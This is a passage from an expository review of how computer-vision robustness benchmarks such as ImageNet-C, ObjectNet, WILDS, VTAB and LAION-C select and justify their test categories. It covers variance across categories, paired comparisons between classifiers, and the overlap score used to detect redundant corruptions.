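*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) followed earlier studies in using only severity 5, which leaves 750,000 images. This takes more computation than the random draw and measures accuracy only under the heaviest corruption.

Commercial multimodal models complicate the split because they can answer differently when sent the same image twice, so the tester must also decide how often to repeat each request. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes two plans for language models: running every task once and repeating a random subset, or running fewer tasks with more repeats and accounting for the uncertainty from the skipped tasks. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) divides a budget among questions, attempts at each question and repeated readings of the same evidence. An ordinary image classifier normally gives the same answer every time, so repeating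 an image wastes money.

### Categories are not random draws

The variance formula assumes that testers draw categories at random, but benchmark designers don't. Mintun and colleagues set the strengths of their ten corruptions so that the baseline's average error would match its average on ImageNet-C. If they did the same with other corruptions, the baseline's average would probably be close to 58% again, and it certainly wouldn't typically be 6.5 points away. The 6.5-point figure applies to drawing ten corruptions at random from a large collection that varies as much as these do.

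Anyone who cares only about these ten corruptions can drop $B$, which leaves a standard error of 0.06 points with 50,000 images per category and 0.6 points with 500. Mintun and colleagues report the baseline's average, from five training runs of the network, with a margin of 0.2 points. That margin is reasonable for the average on these ten corruptions but far too small for a claim about corruptions in general.

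Examiners make the same choice when they calculate how dependable a test is. In *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay marking, each person wrote on two tasks. The dependability coefficient, where 1 is perfect, is 0.77 if the two tasks are treated as a sample of many possible tasks and 0.89 if they are treated as the only tasks of interest.

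The formula also assumes that each category has its own images, whereas ImageNet-C uses the same 50,000 photographs in all of them. If a photograph of a half-hidden lizard is difficult under every corruption, its difficulty doesn't average out over categories. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general method for such designs, which is to give each source of variation its own term, divided by the number of cases sampled from that source. In the extreme case, where all variation within categories comes from the photographs, the second term of the variance is $W/n$ instead of $W/(Kn)$. With ten categories of 500 images each, this raises the standard error only from 6.5 to 6.8 points. With 50 images per category, the standard error rises from 6.8 to 9.1 points, so a tester who uses very few images should draw different photographs for each category.

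Choosing categories deliberately can work better than choosing them at random. Laugros and colleagues built thousands of small benchmarks from their 40 corruptions and calculated how well robustness on each one correlated with robustness on five sets of natural photographs. The average correlation was 0.668 for six corruptions drawn from two of their six groups, and 0.716 for six corruptions drawn from all six groups. The second figure is almost as high as the 0.720 for twelve corruptions from four groups. Using twelve corruptions, two from each of the six groups, raised the correlation only to 0.740. These differences are modest, but they suggest that a tester should add a new kind of corruption before a third variety of blur.

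### Comparing two classifiers

Most people who run benchmarks want to know which of two classifiers is better, and much of the variation between categories cancels out in that comparison. For example, concentric sine waves are hard and Perlin noise is fairly easy for both of Mintun and colleagues' networks. Adding more corruptions like the sine waves to a benchmark would worsen both networks' averages.

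The way to use this is to subtract the two error rates within each category and then study the ten differences. For two scores $X$ and $Y$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y) = \operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Y) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)$$

where the covariance is large and positive if the same categories are hard for both. Treating the two networks as though they had faced different corruptions leaves out the last term and gives a standard error of 9.1 points for the difference between their averages. The ten paired differences have a mean of 2.0 points in AutoAugment's favour and a standard deviation of 5.0, so their standard error is $5.0/\sqrt{10}$, or 1.6 points. Pairing has made the comparison almost six times as precise without a single extra image.

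*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analyzing the paired differences in scores when two language models answer the same questions, and calls the gain in precision "free". *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models.

Even so, ten corruptions are too few to establish that AutoAugment helps against corruptions in general. The 95% interval for its average gain runs from −1.6 to 5.5 points. AutoAugment lowered the error on six corruptions and raised it on four, and most of the average gain comes from one corruption, the blue-noise sample.

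Pairing removes the difficulty that two classifiers share, but not the tendency of each to do well on different categories. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it is often large. Researchers who study practical exams for people have long found that a candidate's score depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recounts. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that interactions between AI models and tasks accounted for more variation than overall differences between the models.

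*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five language models on four safety benchmarks, each with four kinds of surrounding software. About 59% of the random variation came from models doing relatively well on some benchmarks and badly on others. The dependability coefficient was only 0.25, and the study projected that it would rise to 0.51 with twelve benchmarks and eight kinds of software. These figures are very uncertain because only five models were tested (the interval around 0.25 is 0 to 0.88), but they also support adding categories.

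Paired comparisons call for more images in each category than a single average does. $B$ is now the variance of the differences, which is about 25 for AutoAugment, down from 416. If one network is right and the other wrong on 20% of the images in each category, $W$ for the difference is about 2,000 and the best $n$ is about $9\sqrt{a/b}$, four times the earlier figure. With ten categories, the standard error would be 2.5 points with 50 images in each, 1.7 with 500, and 1.6 with 50,000.

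Someone who needs to know a classifier's accuracy in one category should spend the money on images from that category. A railway company that wants to read signals in fog gains nothing from a more precise average over forty corruptions. If it tests 500 foggy images and accuracy is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 4.4 percentage points either way. If it divides those images equally among five severities, the margin at each severity is almost 10 points.

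## How have benchmark designers chosen and defended their test categories?

A budget limits how many test categories a benchmark can have. Designers have mostly chosen the categories by hand, and their published reasons don't always match what they did. The most influential example is ImageNet-C, from 2019.

### ImageNet-C and the case for common corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted corruptions that often turn up in ordinary images. They chose fifteen and arranged them in four families.

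| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* gives a cause for most of its fifteen types of image corruption. For example, Gaussian noise, a fine random speckling, can appear in poor light, and motion blur comes from a fast-moving camera. The paper gives no cause for elastic distortion, which stretches or squeezes small patches of the picture, and no figures for how often any of the fifteen occurs.

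Those figures matter because their own definition of robustness weights each corruption by its frequency in the world. The score that researchers report does not. It starts from the corruption error of a classifier $f$ under a corruption $c$:

$$\mathrm{CE}(f,c) = \frac{\bar{E}(f,c)}{\bar{E}(\text{AlexNet},c)}$$

$\bar{E}(f,c)$ is the classifier's error rate under corruption $c$, averaged over the five severities, and the denominator is AlexNet's average on the same images. The final score, mCE, is the unweighted average of the fifteen corruption errors, written as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, VGG-19 scores 88.9, ResNet-50 scores 76.7, and the much larger ResNeXt-101 scores 62.2.

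Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a classifier's error rate on each corruption by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. This also gives more weight to gains on the corruptions that AlexNet handled well, whether or not they are common. For example, if AlexNet errs on 90% of noisy images and 60% of brightened ones, a new classifier that cuts its error rate by 9 percentage points on both improves its corruption error by 10 points under noise and 15 under brightness.

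They also published a second score, which measures only how much a classifier's error rate rises from clean images to corrupted ones. ResNet-50 scores 105.0 on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet. Its better mCE came mostly from higher accuracy on all images, and they concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks.

ImageNet-C's designers discouraged training on its fifteen corruptions, since that makes a classifier look more robust than it is. They supplied four extra corruptions for tuning, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (as from mud on a lens) and altered colour saturation. Later users have combined the two sets. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* counts all 19 as ImageNet-C, and *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports scores on all of them for smaller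 images, but uses only the original fifteen for comparisons with published results. Anyone who tunes on the four extras and then reports scores on all 19 has tuned on part of the test.

### Are fifteen corruptions "diverse and numerous"?

Hendrycks and Dietterich argued that progress on ImageNet-C should indicate general gains in robustness because its corruptions are "diverse and numerous". They counted 75 corruptions by counting each of fifteen programs once at each of its five severities. They grouped the programs by type but did not measure how differently the programs affect classifiers. Seven of the fifteen add noise or blur, and Laugros and colleagues later found that a classifier's loss of accuracy under one blur predicts its loss under another fairly well.

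One of their own experiments counts against the claim. Batch normalization is a step that rescales a network's intermediate values. Adding it to VGG-19 lowered the corruption error on all fifteen corruptions, and the mCE fell from 88.9 to 81.6. But the network became less robust on ImageNet-P, the companion benchmark from the same paper.

ImageNet-P consists of sequences of gradually changing frames, and its main measure is how often the predicted label flips from one frame to the next. ResNet-18's label flipped 15.6% of the time when the picture gradually changed in scale. The result for VGG-19 shows that gains on all fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions need not extend even to a closely related test. It doesn't show that those gains were an illusion, because the flip rate measures consistency, and a classifier can be consistently wrong. Some larger networks improved on both benchmarks.

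Hendrycks and Dietterich limited ImageNet-P to ten kinds of change to save space and time. Even ten require 15 million forward passes, four times as many as ImageNet-C, because each is applied to 50,000 photographs with at least 30 frames per photograph. Six of the ten come from ImageNet-C, and the others slide, rotate, tilt or rescale the picture. Saving space and time explains why they used only ten kinds, but not why they kept snow and dropped fog.

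Other researchers have since extended the list. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *Larger is not Better*, consider ImageNet-C's corruptions insufficient to represent everything that can happen to an image. Besides the deliberately dissimilar corruptions from Mintun and colleagues, they describe ImageNet-3DCC, which uses scene depth to make effects such as fog more realistic, and CCC, which applies corruptions in pairs whose strengths change over time. They still think such artificial sets are worth using because they allow broad comparisons, even though they miss some real conditions.

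### Collections of real photographs

*ObjectNet* justifies its selection by analogy with controlled experiments. In most photo collections, chairs stand upright in dining rooms, and a classifier can exploit this pattern. Contributors were therefore asked to photograph household objects at home in one of four rooms, from one of three camera angles and at one of 50 rotations, all assigned at random. A phone app showed the required position with a box rather than a picture of the object, since a picture might have led people to pick an object that looked similar.

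The team randomized the conditions but did not choose the objects at random. It listed 420 common household objects and removed 55 for reasons such as being hard to move (beds) or possibly unsafe to handle (fire alarms). It dropped another 52, such as golf clubs, because too few people owned them. That left 313, of which 113 are also ImageNet classes. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports 18,574 photographs in those 113 classes, so an ordinary ImageNet classifier can be scored on only 37% of the collection.

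There is good evidence that the team picked conditions that affect accuracy. Accuracy differed by about 15 percentage points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between camera angles. Classifiers regained most of their lost accuracy when tested only on the favourable conditions. People scored around 95% in a small trial, so the objects in the photographs were still recognisable.

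ObjectNet's random conditions are often unusual in real homes, so its accuracy figure doesn't predict how well a classifier would do there. The figure gives an upside-down teapot in a bathroom the same weight as a teapot on a kitchen counter. But every photograph is labelled with its room, angle and rotation, so a user who knows how common each one is can reweight the results.

Control was also expensive. The 95,824 photographs cost about $24,000 in wages, based on the team's estimates of 1.5 minutes per photograph and $10 an hour. The team then discarded almost half of them. In 23% of cases, people who didn't have the right object had photographed a picture of one on a screen.

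Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) prioritised realism in *WILDS*, assembling ten datasets from practical applications. Four involve labelling whole images: animals in wildlife camera pictures, tumours in tissue slides, genetic changes in cells and land use in satellite photographs. They worked with specialists in each field and required that a dataset reflect a real use, that the shift between training and test data substantially reduce accuracy, and that a better training method have some chance of overcoming it.

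The tumour data met the requirement for a drop, since a classifier was right 93.2% of the time on slides from the hospitals that supplied its training data but only 70.3% on slides from a new hospital. Koh and colleagues left out other datasets because they found no large drop, including one of driving scenes from different places, and described the rejected datasets in an appendix. Anyone who treats WILDS as a sample of natural shifts will therefore conclude that such shifts nearly always cause a large drop, because the designers removed cases in which they didn't.

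The benchmark's designers checked that a drop in performance came from the shift between training and test data. Wheat plants grow closer together in some regions, for example, so detecting them there may be harder even for a model trained on local images. Where they could, the designers trained a second model partly on data from the test region and compared the two models on the same test images. They rejected a dataset of New York police stops after finding that training on the worst-served groups didn't reduce the gaps in performance.

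WILDS also has a sampling frame, which is rare among these benchmarks. Its wildlife pictures come from 323 cameras, which Koh and colleagues divided at random between training and testing. Researchers can therefore use results on the test cameras to estimate statistically how well a classifier would perform on cameras like these 323, but not on a camera on another continent.

VTAB, the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, has the most explicit statement of what its tasks are supposed to represent. It measures how well a pretrained network learns a new task, usually from 1,000 labelled examples. In *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) defined the ideal score as an average over "Tasks that a human can solve, from visual input alone". Nobody can draw tasks at random from that population, and new ones are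 expensive to collect, so the team picked 19 by hand.

Seven of the 19 tasks use everyday photographs, four use satellite or medical images, and eight concern the structure of a scene, such as how many objects it contains. To check the selection, Zhai and colleagues asked people to learn six of the tasks from 20 examples per class. People counted objects correctly 99.0% of the time but recognised tumours correctly only 68.0% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. These results support the claim that people can solve tasks of these kinds, but they can't show that the 19 are a balanced selection from everything people can do.

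Convenience also affected the choice of tasks. Zhai and colleagues turned every task into classification so that one program could run them all, which ruled out tasks that need an answer for each pixel. Training and testing a ResNet-50 on the 19 tasks took three hours on a single GPU. Zhai and colleagues also tried seven other ways of combining the results, and the ranking of methods changed little. But all seven included every task, and *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) found that rankings of 32 models could change when the score included only some groups of tasks.

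### How training on web images aged ImageNet-C

When ImageNet-C appeared, researchers usually trained classifiers on ImageNet, where heavy blur and noise are uncommon. Many now train on hundreds of millions of images gathered automatically from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests unfamiliar corruptions. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures, so a high score may now reflect training on such images. *Robust-GCD* (2026) makes a similar assumption, describing images collected at scale as susceptible to camera shake, sensor noise and repeated compression.

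Hendrycks and Dietterich originally wanted corruptions that were common in the world and also new to the classifier. These aims conflict once the training data include a large part of the web, because the classifier has then already seen the common corruptions.

Finding such pictures doesn't establish how many there are, or that training on them makes a classifier robust. The networks that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026 had each trained on more than a hundred million images, and everyday changes still hurt their performance. Someone choosing a classifier for traffic cameras needs it to work in fog, whether or not its training images included fog. ImageNet-C is outdated mainly as a test of how classifiers handle unexpected changes.

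Li and colleagues made their own distortions. They tried a larger pool on current models and found that the models handled the simpler ones well. They then kept six that were rare even in web-scale data and that each tested an ability relevant to recognising objects. The glitch effect, for instance, destroys texture, which many networks rely on. The geometric shapes, much like a kaleidoscope pattern in an earlier collection of attacks, test whether a classifier can recognise a partly hidden object.

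The table gives accuracies averaged over five severities. This version of ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet. EVA-G is a much larger network and had the highest average among the classifiers with published scores.

| Distortion | What it does | ResNet-50 (%) | EVA-G (%) | Best person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds the picture from small photographs of matching colour | 28.0 | 48.8 | 58.0 |
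| Vertical lines | Redraws it in short, bent strokes | 18.8 | 53.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and separates the colours | 20.8 | 70.8 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares | 23.4 | 97.2 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with circles, squares and stars | 21.2 | 81.0 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | Covers it with patches of other photographs | 7.0 | 53.4 | 35.7 |
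| Average | | 19.9 | 67.5 | 55.2 |

Li and colleagues merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat and tool, because people in an experiment can't be expected to learn hundreds of labels. They used 273 photographs per class, or 4,368 in all, and applied six distortions to each photograph at five severities, which produced 131,040 test images. They chose this number so that a difference of 3 percentage points between two models would be statistically significant.

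That calculation covers only the sampling error from the choice of images. EVA-G averaged 0.7 points more than the second-best network, EVA02-L, but it was 7.4 points behind on glitched images and 12.8 ahead on stickers. If the six distortions were a random sample of artificial distortions, the standard error of the average difference would be about 3.1 points. There are enough images to detect a 3-point gap on these six distortions, but a different six could easily reverse a gap of that size.

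The full comparison involved 58 models and 19 people. Each person saw 600 distorted pictures for 2.5 seconds each, with two seconds after each one to choose a class. People averaged 47.0%. Two commercial multimodal models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a subset of the images. Li and colleagues concluded that the best models now match or outperform the best people on unfamiliar distortions, whereas people had been far ahead a few years earlier. The table shows that people still did better than EVA-G when a distortion broke up the picture, but much worse when it covered the object or changed the lighting.

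The evidence that LAION-C's distortions are unfamiliar is mixed. Its designers point out that models do worse on it than on ImageNet-C, but they chose the distortions partly for being difficult, and a picture can be difficult without being new. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features a network extracts from two collections of images, provides better evidence. The distance from LAION's web images was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

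Li and colleagues also checked that the task was possible by training one large network on distorted ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on the strongest vertical lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the images evidently still held enough information for a network to use, although the researchers suspect that it used features people would not.

### What LAION-C gives up in realism

Outside a laboratory, classifiers rarely have to label images like those in LAION-C, such as a dog made of 784 tiny photographs. Accuracy on LAION-C therefore doesn't directly predict accuracy in ordinary use, and there are no observed frequencies for deciding how much weight to give mosaics relative to checkerboards. Li and colleagues defend the distortions as a stand-in for unforeseen inputs. This defense holds only if classifiers that handle stickers and glitches well also tend to handle unforeseen inputs well,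 and tests on the same six distortions can't show whether they do.

Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on the older benchmark, ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.66, which means they ordered roughly 83% of model pairs the same way. A developer who only wanted to know which of two such models was better would usually have reached the same conclusion using ImageNet-C.

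Severe artificial distortions can also reward models that rely on the background. The stickers cover about 66% of the object at the lowest severity and 92% at the highest, but Li and colleagues think models may still find the right label from the background. A robustness test should reveal this fault, which also appeared in the earlier example of a network that recognised cars by the highway behind them.

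LAION-C will also become less useful as a test over time. Its code and images are public, so developers can generate unlimited training examples, although Li and colleagues ask them not to. ObjectNet's team put a one-pixel red border around every photograph so that others could search for copies in training data. A similar border wouldn't solve the problem for LAION-C, because developers can generate new images with the same distortions, such as mosaics.

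### Selections from late 2025 and 2026

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods that adjust a classifier while it is running, still treats the fifteen corruptions of 2019 as a standard benchmark. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) takes its six families of image corruption from established benchmarks and says they cover a diverse range of damage. Reusing familiar categories makes new results comparable with old ones, but it also carries over any gaps in the original selection.

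Researchers disagree about which severities to use. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* kept only severity 5, but *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a network's internal representation of an image, excludes it because such heavy corruption often hides the object. *SwordBench* also keeps only two of 19 corruptions, Gaussian noise and shot noise, mostly because only these two reduced accuracy consistently across different networks. This is a sensible way to get a clear signal for comparing editing methods, but it uses two closely related kinds of noise to represent all corruptions.

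*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) instead uses a broad set of 37 corruptions: fifteen from ImageNet-C, the ten from Mintun and colleagues, and twelve from ImageNet-3DCC. It also applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to the photographs that Recht and colleagues collected. This breadth guards against a training method that works only on corruptions resembling one list. It is weaker protection against developers who have studied the lists, since all three are public.

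WILDS, LAION-C and SwordBench all favoured categories in which models did badly, though difficulty was not always among the stated aims. Hard cases separate good classifiers from poor ones, but the average error rate on them overstates how often classifiers fail in general. Choosing categories by difficulty also ties the selection to the models available at the time.

Other aims conflict directly, such as testing common corruptions and testing new ones. A corruption that is frequent enough to matter in daily use is probably in the training data already. Frequency should usually take priority for someone deploying a classifier, and novelty for someone studying how classifiers generalise. The table compares the choices made in the five benchmarks.

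| Criterion | ImageNet-C | ObjectNet | WILDS | VTAB | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Judged common, but not measured | Conditions drawn evenly | Real uses, kept if accuracy fell | Not a criterion | As rare as possible |
| Variety | 15 corruptions in four families | Four rooms, three angles, 50 rotations | Ten datasets from different fields | 19 tasks in three groups | Six distortions testing different abilities |
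| Novelty | Training on test corruptions discouraged | No training set, and tuning forbidden | New hospitals, cameras or periods in some datasets | No earlier training on test tasks | Distortions rare in web images |
| Legibility to people | Assumed | About 95% in a small trial | Not a criterion | Trial on six tasks | 47% on average |
| Speed | 3.75 million forward passes | 18,574 passes for ImageNet classes | No stated limit | Three hours for a ResNet-50, with training | 131,040 passes |

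## How can one tell whether a selection is varied or repeats itself?

A list of fifteen corruptions may contain far fewer than fifteen different tests. If every classifier that is robust to one kind of noise is equally robust to two others, testing all three takes three times as many forward passes as testing one, adds almost no information, and triples the weight of noise in the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich grouped their corruptions by type, which can't show whether the tests are redundant in this way. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) proposed training networks to find out.

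### The overlap score

Two corruptions overlap if becoming robust to one tends to bring robustness to the other. To measure this for corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, Laugros and colleagues follow six steps:

1. Apply each corruption to the training images, which gives two altered training sets.
2. Train three networks of the same design with the same settings: $m_1$ with images altered by $c_1$, $m_2$ with images altered by $c_2$, and a standard network on clean images only.
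3. Apply each corruption to the test images.
4. Measure the accuracy of all three networks on the clean test images and on both corrupted versions.
5. Divide each network's accuracy under a corruption by its own accuracy on clean images. The result, $R_c^m$, is the robustness of network $m$ to corruption $c$.
6. Combine these numbers into the overlap score:

$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

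In the first fraction, the numerator is how much robustness to $c_2$ a network gains by training on $c_1$, and the denominator is how much it gains by training on $c_2$ itself. The second fraction swaps the two corruptions. The score is 1 if the corruptions are identical and 0 if training on either one adds no robustness to the other.

Suppose the standard network has a robustness of 0.4 to both corruptions, and each specialist reaches 0.9 on the corruption it was trained on. On the other corruption, $m_1$ reaches 0.6 and $m_2$ reaches 0.5. Training on $c_1$ therefore gives $0.2/0.5 = 40\%$ of the possible gain on $c_2$, and training on $c_2$ gives $0.1/0.5 = 20\%$ of the possible gain on $c_1$. The overlap score is the average of the two, 0.3.

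The average doesn't show which corruption helps the other. Shares of 60% and 0% also give 0.3, although only one of the two corruptions could then stand in for the other. The score also replaces negative values with 0, so it treats harm as no effect. Such harm may be real. *Robust Weight Signatures* (2023) trained networks on one corruption at a time, tested them on the others, and concluded that different families of corruption may even offset each other's robustness.

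The score is also unstable for mild corruptions. If the standard network has a robustness of 0.90 to brightening, one trained on brightened images might reach only 0.93. A network trained on another corruption would then achieve a third of that gain if it scored 0.91 and two thirds if it scored 0.92. Retraining the same network with a different random start can easily change its robustness by 0.01.

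### What the score showed about ImageNet-C

Laugros and colleagues calculated overlap scores for all 105 pairs of ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions. They used 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and two network designs, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which gave very similar results. This took thirty trained networks and two weeks on a single Nvidia V100 GPU. Each specialist is reused for every pair that includes its corruption, so adding a sixteenth corruption would require one more network per design, each taking about eleven hours to train at the same pace.

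The three kinds of noise overlapped heavily with one another. The broader group of corruptions that damage an image's fine texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlapped heavily. *Robust Weight Signatures* later found much the same pattern, in which training on one corruption mostly helped with others of the same family.

To test whether this affects scores, Laugros and colleagues split ImageNet-C into two groups. One held the eight corruptions that overlapped most with the rest (three noises, four blurs and pixelation), and the other the remaining seven. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four networks trained to be more robust. SIN+IN was trained partly on photographs repainted in the style of artworks, AugMix on blends of altered copies, ANT on noise designed to cause errors, and DeepAugment on pictures distorted by a second, deliberately damaged network.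 The table gives corruption errors, where lower is better. The last two columns cover new corruptions that hide part of the picture.

| Network | Noise, blur, pixelation | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

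All four networks improved more on the first group than on the second. DeepAugment gained 22 points on the first and 10 on the second, and ANT gained 21 and 5. Laugros and colleagues attribute this directly to the benchmark's imbalance, since the developers of AugMix, ANT and DeepAugment had used ImageNet-C to judge their progress. That is plausible but hard to establish from five networks. Texture damage may also be easier to train against, and ANT trains on noise. DeepAugment's gain was proportionally larger in the first group too, where it cut the ordinary network's error score by 27%, compared with 14% in the second, so the ordinary network's higher starting error in the first group explains little of the difference.

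The imbalance can decide which network looks better. ANT beats AugMix on the first group and loses to it on the second, and ANT has the better average whenever the first group carries more than a third of the weight. ImageNet-C gives that group 53%, because it contains eight of the 15 corruptions. A tester who thinks those eight amount to only three kinds (noise, blur and pixelation), and counts the other seven separately, would have ten kinds in total, give the first group 30% and prefer AugMix.

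To look for gaps in the fifteen corruptions, Laugros and colleagues programmed several more, such as rain and shearing, and found two, border and obstruction, that did not overlap with any of the fifteen. Border paints a frame of one shade, 10 to 45 pixels thick, around the image. Obstruction places a plain square, 50 to 120 pixels wide, somewhere in the image, hiding between 5% and 29% of a 224 by 224 picture. Three of the four robust networks did worse than the ordinary one on both corruptions. The fourth, AugMix, did slightly better on border and equally well on obstruction.

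Doing well on ImageNet-C does not imply doing well on these two corruptions, so the benchmark doesn't cover them. This gap affects ordinary photographs, where objects are often partly hidden behind something else. The stickers and geometric shapes used by Li and colleagues also test whether a classifier can recognize partly hidden objects.

The overlap score is more reliable for finding a gap in a benchmark than for ruling one out. If a corruption scores 0.3 against one member of the benchmark, some robustness to that member carries over to it, but a classifier could still do well on the benchmark and badly on that corruption.

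### Six groups of corruptions

Laugros and colleagues suggested adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none already there. In a follow-up study of 40 candidate corruptions, they tested what makes a selection useful, and the results give reason to relax that rule.

They described each candidate by its list of 40 overlap scores, so that two corruptions counted as similar if they overlapped with the same others. They then grouped the lists with K-means, a standard algorithm that places $K$ centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing. They raised $K$ one at a time and stopped at six, when lists in the same group had an average correlation above 0.5. A stricter threshold would have produced more groups.

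Five of the six groups are spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixture whose members overlap much less, and Laugros and colleagues expect that a longer list of candidates would have split it up. The groups came from small networks trained on 100 classes, but they also fitted the 21 published classifiers described earlier, whose losses correlated at 0.67 within groups and 0.10 between them.

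Laugros and colleagues then checked whether a selection that draws on more groups is a better guide to natural shifts. For each of six plans, such as "three corruptions from each of two groups", they drew 1,000 random benchmarks. They measured how much accuracy each of the 21 classifiers lost on a benchmark, how much it lost on each of five natural test sets, and how closely the two sets of losses correlated. The table gives the average correlations for four of the plans, next to those for the two existing benchmarks. (For ImageNet-P, which consists of sequences of frames, they used its flip rate.)

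| Natural test set | 3 from each of 2 groups | 2 from each of 3 groups | 1 from each of 6 groups | 3 from each of 6 groups | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled ResNet-50s) | 0.667 | 0.680 | 0.701 | 0.729 | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 0.635 | 0.653 | 0.678 | 0.707 | 0.565 | 0.437 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.651 | 0.674 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.641 | 0.511 |
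| ObjectNet | 0.695 | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.796 | 0.807 | 0.823 |
| ImageNet-V2 (the rebuilt test set) | 0.691 | 0.733 | 0.751 | 0.785 | 0.857 | 0.920 |
| Mean | 0.668 | 0.694 | 0.716 | 0.748 | 0.702 | 0.650 |

The first three plans all use six corruptions, so the correlation rises from one plan to the next because the corruptions come from more groups. Six corruptions, one from each of six groups, did slightly better on average than ImageNet-C's fifteen. Taking three from each group did better still, even though corruptions in the same group overlap. Overlapping corruptions are not interchangeable, so a strict rule against any overlap would have excluded useful tests.

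Balance between the groups also matters. Laugros and colleagues started with benchmarks that had two corruptions per group, then swapped corruptions to make the numbers uneven while keeping every group represented. When the six groups had four, three, two, one, one and one corruptions, the mean correlation fell only from 0.740 to about 0.729. In the most uneven case, one group had seven corruptions and the others had one each. The mean correlation was then 0.680, which made those twelve corruptions a worse guide than six balanced ones.

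ImageNet-Syn2Nat is a selection of eighteen corruptions, published as an example for others to use. It was chosen from the benchmarks with three corruptions per group because its corruptions overlapped least within their groups. Its mean correlation was 0.748, the same as the average for random selections of that type, so choosing for low overlap within groups brought no visible benefit.

### The exception of ImageNet-V2

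The result reversed for ImageNet-V2, the set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P predicted performance on it much better than the balanced selections did, and they also predicted performance on ObjectNet slightly better. Laugros and colleagues did not determine why.

ImageNet-V2 may test almost the same thing as the ordinary ImageNet validation set. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) tested twelve networks trained mostly on unlabelled images. Accuracy on the validation set correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but only between 0.6 and 0.7 with accuracy on artistic renditions and sketches. DINO, the best of the twelve on the validation set, came seventh on renditions and eighth on sketches, while MoCo rose from third to first on both.

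If ImageNet-V2 mainly measures how good a classifier is at ordinary photographs, a varied selection of corruptions adds little there. That doesn't explain why ImageNet-P, which measures how often a label flips between frames, does best of all. Without ImageNet-V2, the mean correlation is 0.739 for the eighteen-corruption selections and 0.664 for ImageNet-C. This gap is wider than the one in the table, where the means are 0.748 and 0.702.

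### How far the results carry

All these correlations come from the same 21 classifiers. For a single correlation of 0.716 across 21 independent classifiers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.88. Drawing a thousand benchmarks per plan doesn't narrow it, because the classifiers stay the same. Differences between plans are more certain, since every plan is tested on the same classifiers and the correlations rise steadily across the first four columns of the table in all five rows. The small lead of six balanced corruptions over ImageNet-C is much weaker evidence of a real difference. Laugros and colleagues report that their correlations are statistically significant, but this only shows that the correlations differ from zero, not from each other.

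The 21 classifiers are also not independent. Eight are versions of ResNet-50, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because ResNet-50 networks had mislabelled them. Fifteen use a method meant to increase robustness, which makes differences between corruptions larger than they would be among ordinary classifiers. The 40 candidate corruptions were also not drawn from a list of all corruptions, so the six groups describe only those 40.

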